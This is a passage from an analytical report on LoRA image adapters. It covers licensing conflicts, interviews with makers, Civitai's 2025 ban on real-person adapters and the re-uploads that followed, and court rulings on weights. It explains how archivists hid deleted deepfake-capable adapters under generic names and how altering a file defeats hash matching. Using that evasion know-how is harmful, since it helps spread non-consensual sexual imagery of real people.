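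Ownership also looks doubtful for many other adapters. Fictional characters were the subject of 30% of the paid requests that Ghosh and colleagues studied, and the busiest cluster of tags that Wagner and Cetinić found on Civitai centred on anime and franchises such as *Dragon Ball* and *One Piece*. Fans probably made most of these adapters. It would be hard to identify an illustrator among them who had published an adapter of their own style, and if a stranger used that adapter to make pornography at home, the use would appear in the data only as a download.

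## Licence records and interviews with adapter makers

Whether a downloader has misused an adapter depends partly on what they had permission to do. The base model's developer sets a licence that covers what people build from the model, and the adapter's maker, the person who trained it, sets further permissions on the hub page.

### Terms that pass down from the base model

Many base models have licences that restrict how people may use them. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes the OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face has promoted. Among other things, these prohibit making realistic pictures of people or events without disclosing that the pictures are artificial. Early Stable Diffusion models have a licence of this type. People may publish adapters for them on different terms, as long as those terms include at least the same restrictions on use.

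Some licences pass more conditions on to derived models. Under the Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD (modified)*, training a model or combining it with another counts as modifying it. Anyone who shares the result must include the licence text and choose terms that allow everything the original allows. The modified licence also bars paid websites from running the model, except Civitai, Tensor.Art and Hugging Face.

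Such restrictions do little for the depicted person. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License*, for the most widely used Flux model, forbids uses that violate other people's rights. But it states that it gives no rights to third parties, so an actor could not sue under it over a fake endorsement. The company could end the user's licence if it learned of the picture and chose to act.

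### Permissions that the maker sets

*Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) reports that hubs attach the base model's licence to models made from it and let makers choose some further terms. According to its developer documentation, Civitai stores permissions for each model that cover whether users must give credit, which commercial uses are allowed, whether users may share merges, and whether those merges may have different permissions.

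The documentation's example is an anime model with about 1.27 million downloads. Its uploader lets people use it without credit, sell images made with it, and share merges on different terms. The uploader also lets Civitai's paid generator run it, but has not allowed other paid services to run it or people to sell the model itself.

Other makers write their own licences. One such licence in ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of licence texts, lets people run a model on their own hardware and sell the pictures, but bars merging, redistribution and any service, even a free one, that generates pictures for others. A merge of four adapters can therefore involve five sets of terms, including the base model's, and the merged weights contain no record of them.

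Users often find the licence terms confusing. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *licensing*, mwoloszczak asked whether people could sell images made with a model, because the wording on Civitai seemed misleading. The model's maker thanked the user and corrected the wording.

### A permission that the base licence rules out

Suppose the illustrator trained the style adapter on FLUX.1 [dev] and set Civitai's permissions to let people sell images, sell the adapter and run it on other paid services. Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* lists LoRAs as derivatives of the model. Under the original licence, people may use and distribute derivatives only for non-commercial purposes. Anyone who shares one must include the licence and a notice. Recipients get their rights directly from Black Forest Labs, so the illustrator cannot give them more rights than the company does.

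| Illustrator's setting | Original FLUX.1 [dev] licence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People may sell the adapter | Non-commercial distribution only | Sellers need a commercial licence from Black Forest Labs |
| Other paid services may run it | No use that earns revenue | Each service needs a commercial licence |
| People may sell images | One clause allows commercial use of images, another bars commercial use of data the model produces | Unclear |

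The third conflict lies within the licence itself. According to the company's help page, a paid licence for a related model covers commercial use of the model "and its outputs", which suggests that people who sell images need to pay. But in the forum thread *Can You Legally Use BlaireSilver13/youtube-thumbnail for Commercial Projects?*, about a LoRA for the same model, one user replied that commercial use of the LoRA looked impossible, since it doesn't work without the base model, but that the images seemed unrestricted.

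The illustrator's licence could also be stricter than the base model's licence allows. In the earlier example, it forbade commercial use and the print seller ignored it. With a FLUX.1 adapter, the seller could argue that the rights came from Black Forest Labs, which allows commercial use of images. The illustrator could reply that the company's licence stops adapter makers from restricting its models, but not from restricting their own adapters. The wording of the company's licence supports both arguments, so the illustrator could not count on winning.

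Licence terms vary by base model. Black Forest Labs' *Can I use the API for a commercial application?* lists a newer model, FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. The larger version requires a commercial licence. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, Stability AI's licence lets people with less than $1 million in annual revenue sell models without paying.

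The illustrator could instead buy a commercial licence from Black Forest Labs and offer the LoRA to paying users. But the company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require customers to delete their derivatives when the licence ends, so an illustrator who stopped paying would have to delete their own adapter.

A hub's features can also conflict with a base model's licence. In February 2025, Civitai's *Introducing Usage Control* (2025) announced a setting that lets makers offer a model through the site's generator without allowing downloads. This would protect the illustrator's weights, but the Fair AI licence requires anyone who modifies a model and lets people use it over a network to offer them a copy. A maker who used the setting on an adapter for a model under that licence would probably break its terms. Civitai leaves compliance to the maker, explaining that "we do not have visibility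 into the licensing lineage of every model uploaded".

### When the base model's terms change

A maker can comply with every term and still lose some uses of an adapter later. Stability AI banned sexually explicit content made with its models from 31 July 2025. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the site removed the affected models from its generator, along with 563 LoRAs, merges and other derivatives, and also removed fewer than 6,000 images. The change did not cover the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which stayed available.

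All 563 files remained available for download, so the change had no technical effect on home users. Civitai had acted more broadly in 2024, when it temporarily banned models based on Stable Diffusion 3. Landian News' *Stability AI Announces New License Agreement* reports that the licence terms were unclear and that Civitai feared a future buyer of Stability AI might claim rights over images from fine-tuned models.

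Makers cannot always change their minds after sharing an adapter. ConductAtlas' *Stability AI Terms of Service* (2026) quotes a clause under which makers give users of their model an "irrevocable" licence to use a LoRA and create derivative works from it. An illustrator who shared a style on those terms could not withdraw permission after seeing how people used it.

### How often people keep to the terms

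Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement, in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and about 1.63 million models on Hugging Face up to April 2025. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for software that used any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. After excluding code that mentioned a model without loading it, they had 136,375 projects using 6,999 models.

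They compared the licences at each step and called the loss of obligations licence drift. Under their rules, 128,568 (35.5%) of the 362,424 links between a model and a project broke the model's terms. In 85% of these, the model had a licence written for machine learning, usually with restrictions on use, and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of projects using such models kept a licence of that type. At the earlier step, from datasets to models, 17.5% of links broke the terms.

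The 35.5% rate depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. When the team applied a European Commission compatibility table to the same links, the rate was 3.2%, and with a table from an earlier study it was 1.1%. Those two rates are probably too low, because the tables miss most restrictions in machine-learning licences. But 35.5% may overstate legal breaches, because a project's code can have a permissive licence while the user's computer downloads the model from Hugging Face under the model's own licence.

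The study does not cover the step from base model to adapter, where the illustrator's conflict arose, so its rates cannot be applied to LoRAs, especially those on Civitai, which it also left out. The team estimated that choosing a different licence would fix 86.4% of the conflicts in software projects, which suggests that many come from carelessness or confusion. The illustrator's conflict is harder to fix, because someone who wants to sell a FLUX.1 adapter needs the company's permission or another base model.

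Large organisations also neglect licence paperwork. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 AI releases with permissive licence labels from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face. Only seven (1.5%) included both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of Google's 116 releases or Meta's 133 did. Hobbyists who train adapters are unlikely to be more careful.

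### Interviews with 19 makers

Licence records do not show why makers ignore terms or what they want from a hub. Kang and colleagues interviewed 19 people who make image models independently, mostly as a hobby. They recruited through model hubs, Discord, Reddit and LinkedIn, wrote directly to very active makers, and asked participants to pass on the invitation. All 19 lived in the United States, and 15 were men. Interviews took 75 to 90 minutes, and each participant received a $35 gift card.

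The interviews identified three needs, the first of which was to reduce harm from models after release. All 19 interviewees recognised the danger of models that make sexual images of children or realistic pictures of identifiable people. Twelve wanted hubs to ban models that could cause serious harm, while seven had reservations about strict rules. One of the seven, who made memes of football players, thought a ban on models of real people would limit his humour. Several interviewees said they lost control of a model once they released it.

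One participant had found pornographic images that people made with his model against his wishes. The hub counts could not capture such misuse. His account shows that it happens, but not how often.

The second need was credit for originality. Nine participants worried about other makers drawing attention away from their work, and some described people using their models to produce close imitations. But participants disagreed about what made a model original. Some cited image quality, others a subject no other model could draw or the work of choosing and labelling pictures.

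Many interviewees had themselves used artists' pictures without a confirmed licence. One, who collected and labelled pictures of traditional Korean dress, said he could not find licensed pictures that were affordable and suited his idea. Another argued that the models transform their sources and rarely reproduce them, so he did not feel that using them was stealing. Three chose higher-resolution pictures or copies without watermarks. These accounts support the doubt raised earlier about whether uploaders own what they publish. Kang and colleagues did not interview the artists, who might have described the practice very differently.

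The third need was secure legal ownership, which some participants hoped would bring income each time someone used their model. One bought pictures directly from a hair salon so that he could claim copyright later. Others saw that ownership rights could be used against them, since they had built their models from other people's models and pictures. Three feared that strict ownership would make people less willing to share, which would hurt newcomers most.

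#### What makers want from attribution tools

Kang and colleagues also showed participants two mock-ups of responsible-AI tools. One let a maker list the base model, data and methods behind a model, and the other put a visible mark on generated images that linked to this information. The tools were meant to make a model's origins clear, but participants mainly saw them as ways to protect themselves and become better known. Eight hoped the first tool would help them control how their models were used after release or limit their responsibility for that use. One expected the image mark to bring people to his page, while another worried it might expose private details.

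Four participants suggested a database linking images to the models and makers behind them, which resembles the tracing that watermark researchers propose. But three wanted users to be able to hide the visible mark, and someone making abusive pictures would have good reason to hide it. These were reactions to mock-ups, so they don't show how makers behave when a hub introduces such a tool.

#### What 19 interviews can show

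Interviews are good for finding reasons and practices that hub records miss, such as the six participants who shared their models only in private groups. They cannot establish how common any view is. Twelve of the 19 participants favoured strict bans, but even if the sample had been random, the share of all makers who held that view could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

The sample was also not random. People who make sexual adapters of celebrities had little reason to volunteer for an interview about responsibility, and those who did might have played down what they made. Kang and colleagues developed the three themes partly from the first nine interviews and then showed a draft of them to the other ten participants, whose agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had raised the themes themselves.

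### Copied uploads and the ownership of weights

A maker who finds a copy of their adapter may not be able to prove that the law protects it. OpenModelDB's *What is a license?*, a guide on a hub for image-upscaling models, states that an AI model "is a copyrightable work". That is uncertain, because copyright generally protects human creativity and a training program calculates the weights. A maker could argue that choosing and labelling the training pictures was creative, but it is unclear whether that would give them rights in the weights.

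Without copyright, a licence might still work as a contract. Gorwa and Veale explain that such contracts are stronger when users explicitly accept them, and that Hugging Face lets uploaders require acceptance and contact details before a download. This would also give the illustrator a list of downloaders without the need for a watermark. But a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who got the adapter from a copy on another site may not have done so.

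A maker's complaint can lead a hub to remove a copied model even where a lawsuit might fail. Hugging Face's 2021 terms of service allowed it to remove content at its "sole discretion", and its August 2023 policy restricted content that violates "an applicable License", as Gorwa and Veale document. One participant feared he would lack the evidence to show that he had made his model. A mark in the weights might help him convince a moderator.

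Civitai has offered makers less help with this kind of dispute. Its February 2025 notice advised anyone who believed a derivative model had breached their licence to contact its maker directly. When Stability AI changed its terms five months later, the site restricted 563 derivatives by the deadline. A company that controls a base model has much more influence over a hub than an illustrator whose style someone has copied.

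Private groups provide some of the missing enforcement. One participant described a community that punishes members who use someone's work without consent or sell it as their own, and said that serious makers fear being flagged. But the groups generally did not enforce rules against models that make explicit or abusive pictures unless the harm affected a member, which excludes most of the people whose faces adapters reproduce.

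## The removal and re-upload of real-person adapters

Private groups seldom protect outsiders, so people whose faces adapters reproduce depend largely on the hubs for protection. In May 2025 Civitai banned all adapters that depict real people. Journalists and researchers then tracked some of the files, and their work is good evidence on whether removal from a hub works as a safeguard.

### Moderation before 2025

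Hubs had been improvising for several years. Gorwa and Veale describe how, in the summer of 2022, the researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He used the model to post there more than 30,000 times and published it on Hugging Face, which did not yet have a content policy for such a case. Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the model but offered to keep it online if Kilcher added warnings and the hub switched off the online demo, to make the model harder for less technical people to use. The staff eventually blocked all access.

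Gorwa and Veale list four kinds of tool that hubs had developed by 2023: licences that restrict use, access limits, automated screening and policies developed in public. They consider these tools important but limited.

A hub's suppliers could also force a change. In December 2023, OctoML, which ran image generation for Civitai, began blocking some requests after an investigation by 404 Media. Civitai told users it was looking for another company to handle those requests, and 404 Media soon reported that the site had found a possible replacement.

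### Payment companies and the ban

Until 2025, Civitai's rule against sexual images of real people did not cover adapters trained to depict them, so users made the images elsewhere. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how they downloaded an adapter of a person and another for a sexual act, combined them on their own computers or rented ones, and posted the results on pornography sites and social media. The targets included private people as well as celebrities. Even perfect enforcement of the rule on Civitai's own pages would have done little to prevent this.

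Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai then banned several kinds of extreme content in April 2025, stopped people earning money from content showing real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These changes did not satisfy its card processor. On 20 May, Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* that card payments would end that Friday, but the processor left a day early. Civitai kept the April rules because other processors would not open talks without them.

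Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the full ban on 22 May. It covered any real person, famous or private, even in pictures with no sexual content. It also covered fan art of film characters as a particular actor played them, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. The ban would therefore have required the removal of the illustrator's adapter of the actor in the earlier example, whether or not anyone had misused it.

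Civitai said its prospective payment partners required it to remove real-person adapters that week. It also cited new laws, particularly the Take It Down Act, which the US president had just signed, and the European Union's AI Act. The payment partners' deadline explains the timing better, since the Take It Down Act gave websites another year to set up a process for removing images.

The site also said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might allow likeness adapters to return. Six months later, Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) listed the site's controls, which included automatic detection of celebrities and other real people but no consent check. It gave no error rates for the detection. Card payments had returned in October through a separate site, Civitai Green, and the company credited its moderation for persuading the new processor. Financial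 pressure had changed the hub's rules within weeks, after years of critical reporting had achieved much less.

404 Media reported that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the change. Counts from the previous winter had found about 34,000. The difference is plausible because users were still uploading almost 2,400 a month in December 2024, and the new rule also covered film characters that a celebrity tag might have missed.

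### Matching the copies

Some users had begun saving models as soon as the payment trouble became public. By 27 May more than 100 people had joined a chat server to do this, and by July it had hundreds of members. They did not save everything, because Civitai cut off access to many adapters sooner than they expected. One member told Maiberg that many thousands could not be backed up.

In July 2025, 404 Media reported that more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face. Their pages had names such as "LORA" or "Test model" and did not identify the people depicted, so a search for a celebrity's name would not find them. The people who had saved the files kept an index elsewhere, so the generic names hid the files from moderators and the people depicted much better than from committed users.

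The reporter could identify the files because Wagner and Cetinić had supplied a list of the deleted models' names and hashes. A hash is a number that a standard calculation produces from a file's contents. Civitai uses SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit number, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one. The hash of the word "hello", for example, begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so two different adapters will practically never share one.

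A matching hash is excellent evidence that a file is an exact copy, even if it has been renamed, and nobody has to generate a picture to check. A list of 50,000 hashes takes up 1.6 megabytes, and a computer can compare a new upload with all of them in a fraction of a second. To catch copies uploaded to a different hub, the hub that removed the original would have to share its list.

Hash matching fails once someone alters the file. Rescaling a LoRA's two matrices, as described earlier, or editing the captions stored in the file changes the hash but not the pictures the adapter produces. Merging the adapter into a base model creates an entirely new file. The figure of 5,000 is a minimum because it leaves out altered copies and copies on other sites.

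Exact matching may have worked so well because people building an archive have a reason to keep its files unchanged. If Hugging Face began blocking these hashes, uploaders could start altering the files. The hub would then have to compare the weights themselves or search each file for an undisclosed concept, and both methods take more work and produce errors.

### What Hugging Face removed

Even after the copies were identified, it was unclear whether Hugging Face should delete them. 404 Media found no explicit ban on adapters of real people in the hub's content policy. The policy did ban sexual content made without explicit consent, but an adapter of a face produces such content only if a user asks for it. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might want those for satire. The policy may be stricter than this suggests, because the hub has a separate rule on the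 consent of the people represented. Either way, a moderator would first have to know whom the file depicts.

There was no such doubt about the models Transformer found that were explicitly named after celebrities, or about one made for sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. A few accounts had uploaded much of this material. A Hugging Face spokesperson said its team was always working to identify content that broke the rules and asked people to report it, but did not say whether the company was searching for these files itself.

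Transformer sent Hugging Face the URLs of every model it had reviewed. By 24 July, the company had removed only some of them and had not banned the main uploaders, who still had many similar models on the site. Relying on reports works particularly poorly for files with blank names, because the depicted person is unlikely to find the page.

Most of the material Transformer found seemed to come from the effort to save Civitai's models, but Hugging Face already had a problem with real-person adapters before Civitai's ban. The adapter of the actress had been online for almost five months, so someone had uploaded it well before May.

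The problem remained a year later, in June 2026, when Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one account with more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. The LoRAs' purpose was again clear from their file names, and the hub did not restrict access to them by age.

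Hugging Face had removed the adapter of the actress and some or all of the files from the uploaders identified in 2025, but most of those users still seemed to have accounts. The company did not comment before publication. Transformer did not recount the 5,000 files, so it is unclear how many were still online. Its two investigations show that Hugging Face acted on at least some reports, but that similar files were still easy to find.

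### Requests on Civitai and on forums

There is less evidence about what happened to demand. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* reports that 86% of the paid requests for real people on Civitai that Ghosh and colleagues studied involved LoRAs, but their data end four months before the ban. In February 2026, Biometric Update, relying on *MIT Technology Review*, reported that such requests and the responses to them were still available on the site. This suggests an incomplete clean-up that may have left working adapters available in the responses, but it does not show that users were still posting new requests.

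The best evidence from outside the hubs comes from *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices on Underground Internet Forum Synthetic Non-Consensual Intimate Image* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 282,154 comments from threads on one 4chan board and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, all posted between 9 June and 21 November 2025. They labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand and the rest with software. The Reddit analysis covered advertising for commercial "undressing" apps, so the findings about adapters come from 4chan.

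4chan users mentioned LoRAs more than any other resource, in 13,834 comments, and requested them most often, 5,204 times. Three-quarters of resource requests were for things that help people make pictures independently. Users mentioned file-sharing services in 4,014 comments and model hubs in 1,730. Some long-standing members pointed others to private, encrypted groups. A few said they kept their more extreme pictures for these groups or thought the law did not apply there.

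Mentions of resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, and Medeiros and colleagues suggest that Civitai's removals may have pushed activity there. This is weak evidence, because their data begin 18 days after the ban and so can't show whether file-sharing services were already just as popular on 4chan in April. The rise could also have been caused by news coverage of the re-uploads or by new restrictions on another hub, Tensor.Art, both of which came in July.

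The forum was a poor substitute for a hub in that few requests were met. Only 62 of 17,702 requests for pictures (0.4%) received a reply with a picture or a resource. The rate across all 26,523 requests was 3.7%, which implies about 10% for requests that were not for pictures. The true rates may be higher, because the software misclassified the purpose of many comments and some people may have replied in private.

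The forum did teach people to make their own pictures. Of the users who posted under a name, 71 moved from other roles to posting generated images, and 40 of those 71 had earlier exchanged comments with someone who gave technical advice. Medeiros and colleagues think these advisers were important in getting others to make images. That is plausible, but users who comment a lot are more likely both to meet an adviser and to post pictures, so the figures do not show that the advice caused the change.

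In a roughly comparable case, 4chan shut its "Adult Requests" board, a major source of fake sexual images, in May 2026. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reported that discussion of AI image-making on the forum's technology board then increased in late June and spiked in early August. Hugging Face was among the sites users linked to most.

A search for 41 related terms found more than 36,000 posts between 20 May and 8 September, though some of these were harmless. The Take It Down Act's duties for websites began in the same month as the closure, so it is hard to tell which event caused the increase, or whether interest in image models was growing anyway.

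### More effort or less oversight

The ban may have made abuse harder by breaking up a convenient market. Before May 2025, anyone could search Civitai for a celebrity, compare sample pictures and download a file. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 15 million such downloads. Afterwards, people had to find the files elsewhere. The 5,000 copies on Hugging Face were at most a tenth of the deleted models, although the archivists may have saved the most popular ones first. One prolific maker of non-consensual pornography complained in a Telegram channel that the removals had really affected them.

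404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported in July 2025 that Tensor.Art, an alternative to Civitai, was also temporarily restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities. According to an announcement quoted by 404 Media (2025), the site switched off a feature for importing models from Civitai and blamed requirements from card organisations.

The ban may instead have moved the files to places with less oversight. Civitai's pages had at least named the people depicted, and some of its pages for paid requests let them ask for removal. A person depicted by an adapter that is now named "Test model", or shared within an encrypted group, cannot find it and has nobody to complain to. The ban also did not affect copies already on users' computers. Maiberg doubted that it would slow makers down for long, since they could upload their adapters to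 other sites.

Civitai's ban on real-person adapters probably put off casual users, who had relied on the site's search, far more than the organised users who saved the files. The evidence that adapters became harder to get is strongest for the first weeks. Transformer's findings a year later make a lasting shortage of adapters for the most famous targets unlikely. Private individuals may have benefited more, because fewer people would bother to save and repost an adapter of someone almost unknown, though someone could still train a new one.

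Researchers could settle much of this by searching several hubs every few months for the hashes of the deleted models and recording how often people download each copy. Downloads of celebrity models on Civitai averaged more than half a million a month up to December 2024, so a large and lasting fall across all hubs would support the first reading. Researchers would also need to count newly made adapters, because their hashes would not be on the list of deleted models.

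Applying Medeiros and colleagues' method to the forums would require data from the months before May 2025. It would also require a comparison group, such as forums where people share adapters of fictional characters, to separate the effect of the ban from the general growth in image-making.

Downloads and forum posts are indirect measures of harm. Reports from the people depicted, collected the same way before and after the ban, would be a more direct measure, though many victims never learn that the pictures exist.

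## Court rulings and laws on hosted adapters

Civitai banned adapters of real people mainly to satisfy payment companies. A hub without that pressure may leave similar files online until a court or a law forces it to act. A legal rule can apply to the adapter file, the pictures people make with it, the uploader, the hub or the downloader, but few rules cover all of these. The main rulings on adapters come from Chinese copyright disputes over cartoon characters. Laws on sexual deepfakes mostly concern finished pictures, which a hub that only offers downloads does not handle.

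### The Ultraman adapters

Hangzhou Shuimu ran a website where people could train and publish LoRAs and generate images. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese science-fiction hero, and trained LoRAs on them. Other users could then add these LoRAs to a base model to generate pictures that closely resembled the character. Shanghai Xinchuanghua, which held the copyright, sued for RMB 300,000 and the deletion of all related models, images and data. Shuimu replied that it supplied a neutral tool and that users had provided all the training pictures. It claimed safe harbour, a rule that shields websites that meet certain conditions from liability for what their users post.

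The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in September 2024, and an appeal court upheld its decision that December, according to a case summary by the law firm CMS. The judges found no direct infringement because users decided what to upload, generate and publish. Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *China GenAI Litigation Update* that the court also held that providers have no "general obligation to pre-screen all contents" and are liable only if they are at fault for a specific infringement.

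The court still found Shuimu at fault and held it liable for contributing to its users' infringement, according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*. The court reasoned that Shuimu had adapted open-source models for its customers, earned money from memberships and rewarded users who published models. Ultraman was famous, and infringing pictures appeared on the site's homepage and as LoRA covers. Shuimu said in its terms of service that it would not review uploads. It began blocking and reviewing them after receiving the lawsuit, which showed that it could have done so earlier.

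The court also reasoned that an image generator's operator has trouble foreseeing infringement because the output is normally random, but that a LoRA made the infringement foreseeable by reliably reproducing the same character. This reasoning could extend to a hub that only offers downloads, since a LoRA's cover picture and trigger word usually show what people will make with it. The argument about profit and control fits such a hub less well, because Shuimu also ran the training and the image generation.

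Shuimu had to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs, stop offering the LoRAs, take measures to prevent further infringement and pay RMB 30,000 (about $4,200), a tenth of the claim (Ma, Xu and Wu, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court refused to order the deletion of everything users had uploaded, because users might be studying the images privately or might have a licence. The order therefore covered the files on the site but not any copies elsewhere.

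Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for training. CMS calls it China's first judgment that training a generative model is fair use, and Ma and colleagues read it similarly. Ran and colleagues object that the court mentioned fair use only to explain why it would not order wider deletion, and that nobody had shown that Shuimu trained its own base model on Ultraman. Uploaders are safer relying on Ran and colleagues' reading. Shuimu was the only defendant, so the court did not have to decide whether the users who trained the LoRAs had infringed.

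In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court had taken a stricter view of another website, whose image generator drew Ultraman on request. It held that the site itself had infringed, and considered fault only when setting damages. It ordered the site to block such images and pay RMB 10,000. That case involved no user-made adapter, which may explain the difference. Chinese courts are not bound by each other's decisions, as Ran and colleagues point out, so another court could follow either approach.

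### The user who trained the Medusa adapters

A copyright owner sued both a platform and one of its users in Shanghai. The user had made two LoRAs from more than twenty pictures of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, with the site's "Train LoRA" feature, and published them. In November 2025 the Jinshan district court ordered the user to stop and to pay the owner RMB 50,000 (about $7,350), but found the platform not liable. The owner and the user both appealed, and the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court dismissed both appeals, as Rouse's *News & Cases from China* (2026) reported in its April issue.

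The appeal judges held that training on the pictures and then generating images from the result infringed the owner's rights to copy the work and to make it available online. They cleared the platform because it mainly provided a technical service with substantial lawful uses and could not have foreseen or avoided this user's infringement. Another reason was that it reviewed content, took complaints, and promptly deleted or blocked the material once the owner notified it.

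The Shanghai ruling seems inconsistent with the Hangzhou decision. The Medusa LoRAs also reliably reproduced a character from a well-known series, but the judges did not conclude that the platform should have foreseen the problem. The platforms' conduct probably explains most of the difference. Shuimu had promised not to review anything and displayed Ultraman on its homepage, whereas the Shanghai platform had a working procedure. Ma and colleagues conclude that courts consider how easily a provider could spot the infringement and what reasonable steps it took. If that is right, a hub can meet its duty without catching every infringing file.

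The result helps an illustrator whose portfolio a stranger used for training, since both the stranger and an unresponsive hub could be liable. But copyright generally protects particular drawings and characters, not style. If the LoRA produced new scenes in the illustrator's style, the illustrator would have a harder case than the owner of Medusa.

Copyright may not protect an illustrator's own adapter from being copied and re-uploaded. HLC's case summary, *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, reports that the Jinshan court did not consider the Medusa LoRAs or the images made with them protected works, because the user had contributed too little creative input. An illustrator who drew the training pictures has contributed far more, but mainly to the pictures rather than to the adapter.

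Unfair-competition law may give adapter creators another way to stop copying. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for the video company Douyin, which had trained a model to transform selfies, according to the National Law Review. The court found that a rival had violated Douyin's competitive interest in the model, but that copyright did not protect the model itself. An illustrator who sells access to an adapter might make a similar argument against a commercial copier. A hobbyist who gives an adapter away would have more trouble showing a competitive interest.

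### Whether weights contain a copy

European courts have considered whether a model's weights are a copy of the works used to train it. If they are, uploading the weights to a hub can infringe copyright even if nobody generates a picture with them.

Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion in London. It abandoned its claim about training at trial, because the training had taken place outside the United Kingdom. It still argued that Stability had imported and distributed an unlawful copy by offering the weights through Hugging Face. The judgment, published by The National Archives, quotes the relevant parts of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988:

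- Section 22 covers importing an "infringing copy", except for private and domestic use.
- Section 23 covers distributing one in the course of a business, or on a scale that harms the copyright owner.
- Section 27 includes an imported article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK.

Sections 22 and 23 both apply only if the person knows, or has reason to believe, that the article is an infringing copy. Getty argued that the weights counted as an infringing copy because making them had involved copying, not because they contained its photographs.

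The expert evidence explains why Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stores its training images. One training dataset took up about 220 terabytes, while the finished weights took up 3.44 gigabytes, so the model could not have stored all the images. The experts agreed that it can still produce near-identical copies of some training images.

In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted on 4 November 2025 that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloadable file can qualify (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc*). But she rejected the claim because the model does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works" (quoted in Castanet, *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*).

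A week later the Munich Regional Court reached a different conclusion in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine German songs. The court held that the weights of two GPT-4 models contained the lyrics and that this was a form of copying, even if the weights stored them only as probabilities, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. It held OpenAI, not the users who asked for the lyrics, responsible for what ChatGPT returned. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* adds that simple questions, such as asking for a song's chorus, were enough to produce the text, and that GEMA did not have to show where in the model it was stored.

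The same court extended this reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, a song generator. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also loses some detail, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). It also found that offering the model to users in itself made the songs available to the public. If a court applied that finding to a hub, the hub could infringe by hosting a file that contained a work, regardless of what users did with the file.

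#### The argument applied to an adapter

These European cases concerned large models, but an adapter can have more room for each training picture. A 100-megabyte LoRA trained on 25 pictures has 4 megabytes for each, enough to hold a good compressed copy. The size argument from the Getty case therefore does not rule out storage in a LoRA, although it does for a textual inversion of a few kilobytes. A LoRA with enough room for the pictures may still not contain them, and Wu, Zhang and Wu recovered few from the LoRAs they attacked.

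The Munich test depends on whether a simple prompt brings out the work, so it would probably be easier to meet with a character LoRA. The LoRA's trigger word is meant to bring out the character every time, and a drawn character can itself be a protected work. The case is weaker for a LoRA of an illustrator's general style. An actor whose face an adapter reproduces usually has no rights in the training photographs and so could not bring such a claim.

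The London case also leaves room for claims against people who train adapters in the UK. The judge insisted that her final order, made in December 2025, state that Getty had abandoned its training claims, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them. The High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) contains that order and her reasons for allowing an appeal. Her ruling does not protect someone who copies the illustrator's drawings onto a computer in Leeds and trains a LoRA on them.

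#### The appeals

The judge allowed Getty to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model was new, important and open to reasonable disagreement. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026. If Getty wins, section 23 could cover a hub that distributes such files as a business once it had reason to believe they were infringing copies, though it might have legal protection as a host. Section 22 would still not cover people who download the files for private use.

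OpenAI has appealed the lyrics ruling. It says the court misunderstood how the models work, since they learn statistical patterns and do not store copies that anyone can retrieve, as Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April. Suno has also announced an appeal, according to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*. European law therefore remains unsettled on whether the weights that hubs host are copies.

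### Laws on sexual deepfakes

When an adapter reproduces someone's face, that person has to rely mainly on other laws. The table compares how far these laws extend. The "uploader" column covers someone who has published an adapter but no sexual pictures.

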